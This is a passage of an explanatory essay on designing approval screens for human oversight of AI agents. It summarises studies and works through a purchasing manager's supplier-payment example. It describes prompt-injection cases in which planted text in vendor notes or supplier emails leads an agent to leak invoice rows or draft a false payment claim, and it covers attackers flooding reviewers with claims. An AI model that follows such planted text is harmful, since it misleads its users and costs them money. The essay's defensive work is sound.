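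*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) adds a check against the user's request. The card marks an action as higher risk if it contains a recipient or an amount the user never named. If all the details come from the user, a single tap is enough to approve the action. The manager named the finance lead and asked for a note, so her draft would probably need only the tap. Extending the check to amounts in the note's text would not help much, because she named neither 48,000 nor 40,000 and the card would flag both.

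Consent integrity is necessary because without it the manager could check one note carefully and send another. It is not sufficient, because a false note that the manager approved would also be sent unchanged. Weng promises that the display will be faithful, but not that the person reading it will understand it.

### Showing what led to the action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better when the screen shows more evidence. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy individual invoice rows into the file. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

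In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions. The conventional screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the action. For the auditor's file, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it if it was sent. Reviewers could open the steps behind this statement, but the screen did not tell them whether the action broke the instructions.

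| Screen | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The consequence screen may have been no safer than the log, though reviewers decided a little faster with it. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

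The participants could compare the action with a clear rule, "totals only". The manager only asked where the order stands, so her request contains no rule that the 48,000 breaks. A log would show her that the agent had read the purchasing record and the thread, as she expected. To spot the error, she needs to see the contents of the record.

The statement on the consequence screen is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In a separate test without participants, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would see no warning for the rest. Hossain and colleagues recommend a further study of whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong statements.

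### Sources and false confidence

Showing the manager where each claim came from can make her more confident in a false draft, even though it seems like an obvious improvement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of this, with 12 people each. The participants, all employees of a large technology company, used an interface called Magentic-UI to supervise a web-browsing agent.

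The first study used Magentic-UI's normal display, which lists each of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held two. Participants called the display long and repetitive, and some doubted what the agent had done but decided not to check.

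The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39.1% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52.2% with a short text that cited highlighted screenshots, and 65.2% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and some pointed to the evidence on the screen. One participant criticised citations, saying, "We can only validate by the path they go through." The manager would have the same problem if her agent cited the supplier's email as proof that the dispute was settled, because the link would work and the email would contain that claim.

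For the third study, the researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full list of steps and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
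| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the second row follow from the published averages. They show that the new interface helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more. The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48, and in both the participant accepted a correct answer.

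The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt could have led them to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. There were 11 wrong acceptances per interface, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A grounding check that put a tick beside "48,000 is due" because the supplier's email supports it would encourage the same mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their coding experiment that people need help noticing when they have checked too little to justify their judgement. So the manager's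 screen should also show which evidence is missing.

### A rebuilt screen for the supplier note

Suppose the agent has written, "The missing goods arrived on Monday, the dispute is settled and 48,000 is due." The top of the screen shows the manager's request, the address she entered and the exact text of the draft. Below that, the screen shows three amounts that ordinary code has copied from the purchasing record: 48,000 invoiced, 40,000 payable and 8,000 in dispute. The rest of the screen shows each consequential claim separately.

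| Claim in the draft | Purchasing record | Supplier's email (untrusted) | Message to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 is due | 40,000 payable | 48,000 due | Conflict: draft 48,000, record 40,000 |
| The dispute is settled | 8,000 in dispute | Dispute settled | Conflict: check with your director |
| The missing goods arrived on Monday | No entry | Goods arrived on Monday | Supplier's word only: call the warehouse |

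When a figure in the draft conflicts with the record, the screen shows both without choosing between them, because the record may be out of date. The system holds the draft by default until the conflict is resolved, much as *The Verifiable Action Card* makes "Deny" the default for a risky action. When a claim agrees with the record, the screen shows the relevant text from the record instead of a tick.

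Ordinary code should take each email's sender from the mail system, so that a supplier's message forged to look like it came from the director still appears under the supplier's name. Matching claims to source passages requires a model, which has the same weaknesses here as in a grounding check. If the model finds no source for a claim, the screen should show that, because a blank space could look like approval.

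The elements of the screen can reveal different errors, and the evidence for them varies.

| Element | What it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request, recipient and exact text | Errors visible in the draft itself, such as a link she never asked for | Tested in part: people approved fewer violating requests when Hossain and colleagues added exact details |
| Amounts from the record, with conflicts | Errors visible only against the sources, such as the 48,000 or an omitted dispute | Untested for drafted messages |
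| Source beside each claim | Errors visible only against the sources, such as an email the director never sent | Related display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: faster, but no more errors found |
| Mark on untrusted sources | No error directly, but shows where she has only the supplier's word | Untested for drafted messages |
| Confirmation through a separate channel | Errors that no source on the screen reveals, such as the lie about the goods | Recommended but untested |

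None of these elements handles slanted wording well. If the draft calls the dispute "a small query", the screen can at most show that the phrase came from the supplier.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that screens for agents in general should be organised around the user's expectations for the task instead of a raw list of actions, and should offer evidence afterwards, such as screenshots or short replays. This design is also untested.

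### Confirming facts somewhere else

The manager needs to check the supplier's claim about the goods through a separate channel, one that the attacker can neither write to nor choose. She could find the warehouse's extension in the staff directory and call to ask whether the missing goods for order 1182 have come in. She shouldn't ask in the email thread or call a number that appears in it.

The right person to call depends on who might be lying. If an outsider has taken over the supplier's mailbox and asked for payment to a new bank account, calling the supplier on the number in the original contract would expose the fraud. If the supplier himself is lying about the dispute, that call would be useless, and the manager has to ask her director instead. She would do better to ask him what he agreed with the supplier than whether 48,000 is correct, since a busy director might just say yes.

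The finance lead can apply a similar rule to payments. If he gets a note to pay more than the purchasing record lists as payable, he waits until the director has confirmed the change through a known channel. This protects the 8,000 even if the manager approved the false note without reading it. If the director really has dropped the objection, he can update the record himself, which removes the conflict for everyone.

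Weng also discusses using a separate channel, but for the approval itself, so that a compromised agent can't interfere with what the user sees. A prompt on the manager's phone would do this, but it would show her the same false note, so she would still have to call the warehouse.

None of the experiments described here measured how many false messages such calls would stop. The argument for them is that they give the approver a fact that the supplier's thread cannot change, but they only work if people make them.

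### Choosing when to ask

Some products ask for approval only at the end of a task, while others ask before every action. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, treats the choice between these extremes as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly looked at the result, searched the earlier steps for the first error if something was wrong, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

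The model calculates how much time this takes for each possible set of checks. Let *E*(*i*, *j*) be the expected remaining time if the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and next checks after step *j*. If the times are the same for every step, the formula is

*E*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D* × (*m* − *i*) + *F* + *R* × (*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols mean the following:

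- *C* is the time to confirm a result, *D* the time to inspect one earlier step, *F* the time to explain a correction, and *R* the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that every step after *i* up to *j* is correct, and *Q*(*m*) the probability that the first error is at step *m*.
- *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *E*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*, and it is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.

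Suppose the manager's agent works in two steps. It first works out how much is payable, which it gets right 70% of the time, and then writes the note, which it gets right 90% of the time. Confirming a result or inspecting a step takes the manager 10 seconds, and redoing a step takes the agent 60 seconds. We can leave out *F* because she has to explain each correction no matter when she finds the error.

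Once she has confirmed the first step, the expected remaining time is *V*(1) = 10 + 0.1 × (10 + 60 + *V*(1)), or about 18.9 seconds. The two possible schedules then compare as follows:

- With a check after each step, *V*(0) = 10 + 0.7 × 18.9 + 0.3 × (10 + 60 + *V*(0)), or about 63 seconds.
- With one check at the end, *V*(0) = 10 + 0.3 × (10 + 120 + *V*(0)) + 0.07 × (20 + 60 + 18.9), or about 80 seconds.

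The early check saves about 17 seconds. If the agent got the first step right 98% of the time, the early check would instead add about 8 seconds, and she should check only at the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks timed by the model reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, compared with a single check at the end. Of the participants, 39 preferred the checks timed by the model. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, 2% less when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more when it came late.

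The main difficulty for the purchasing manager is the model's assumption that a person who checks a wrong result will recognise it. If she compares the 48,000 with the invoice and confirms it, the model counts that step as correct from then on. It also accounts only for time, so a mistake worth 8,000 has no more weight than one worth 8. Zhou and colleagues leave other factors, and compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, to future work.

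An early check could still help the manager, even if it didn't affect the model. If the software asked her to open the purchasing record and confirm the amount payable before it showed her a polished draft, she would already have a figure in mind when she read the draft. Nobody has tested this with email drafts.

The timing of supervision also affects which problems a person has to deal with. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success in stopping such actions to the same extent once they were visible. No strategy was best on every subjective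 measure.

Approving a plan in advance wouldn't protect the manager's note, since the planted text leaves the plan unchanged. Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings are more relevant to her because they found that people's interventions depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. A visible conflict between 48,000 and 40,000 is meant to create such a moment.

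### Delay and habituation

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the fuller consequence screen than with the conventional prompt. People also rejected more legitimate requests and rated the work as more demanding. For a manager who reviews 20 drafts a day, the extra reading would take about six minutes.

The consequence screen's drawbacks look larger when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 drafts are corrupted and the study's rates apply, the screen would stop about 31 more corrupted drafts than the conventional prompt. It would also add around 470 hours of reading and lead people to reject about 5,800 more good drafts. Each additional corrupted draft stopped would thus take about 15 hours of reading and lead to 190 unnecessary rejections. That could be worth it if each one would otherwise cost the company 8,000, but probably not if a phone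 call the next day would reveal most of the errors.

Even this estimate may be too favourable. Half the requests in the 20-minute study were violations, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. A manager who sees "untrusted" beside every sentence based on a supplier's email will soon stop noticing the word.

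*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that requesting approval too often can make a system less safe. It also argues that the software must limit how often it makes these requests, because an attacker could otherwise flood the reviewer with them. A supplier could similarly flood the rebuilt screen by filling his emails with small claims that the record can't confirm, so that the important one appears near the bottom of a long list.

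The screen should therefore interrupt the manager only for claims that could cause the company a loss, and leave the other sources one click away. A conflict over the amount payable clearly qualifies. The finance lead's rule takes even less effort, because it requires a call only when following a note would make him pay more than the record allows. It wouldn't catch a note that led him to give up the dispute, since the director would then change the record himself.
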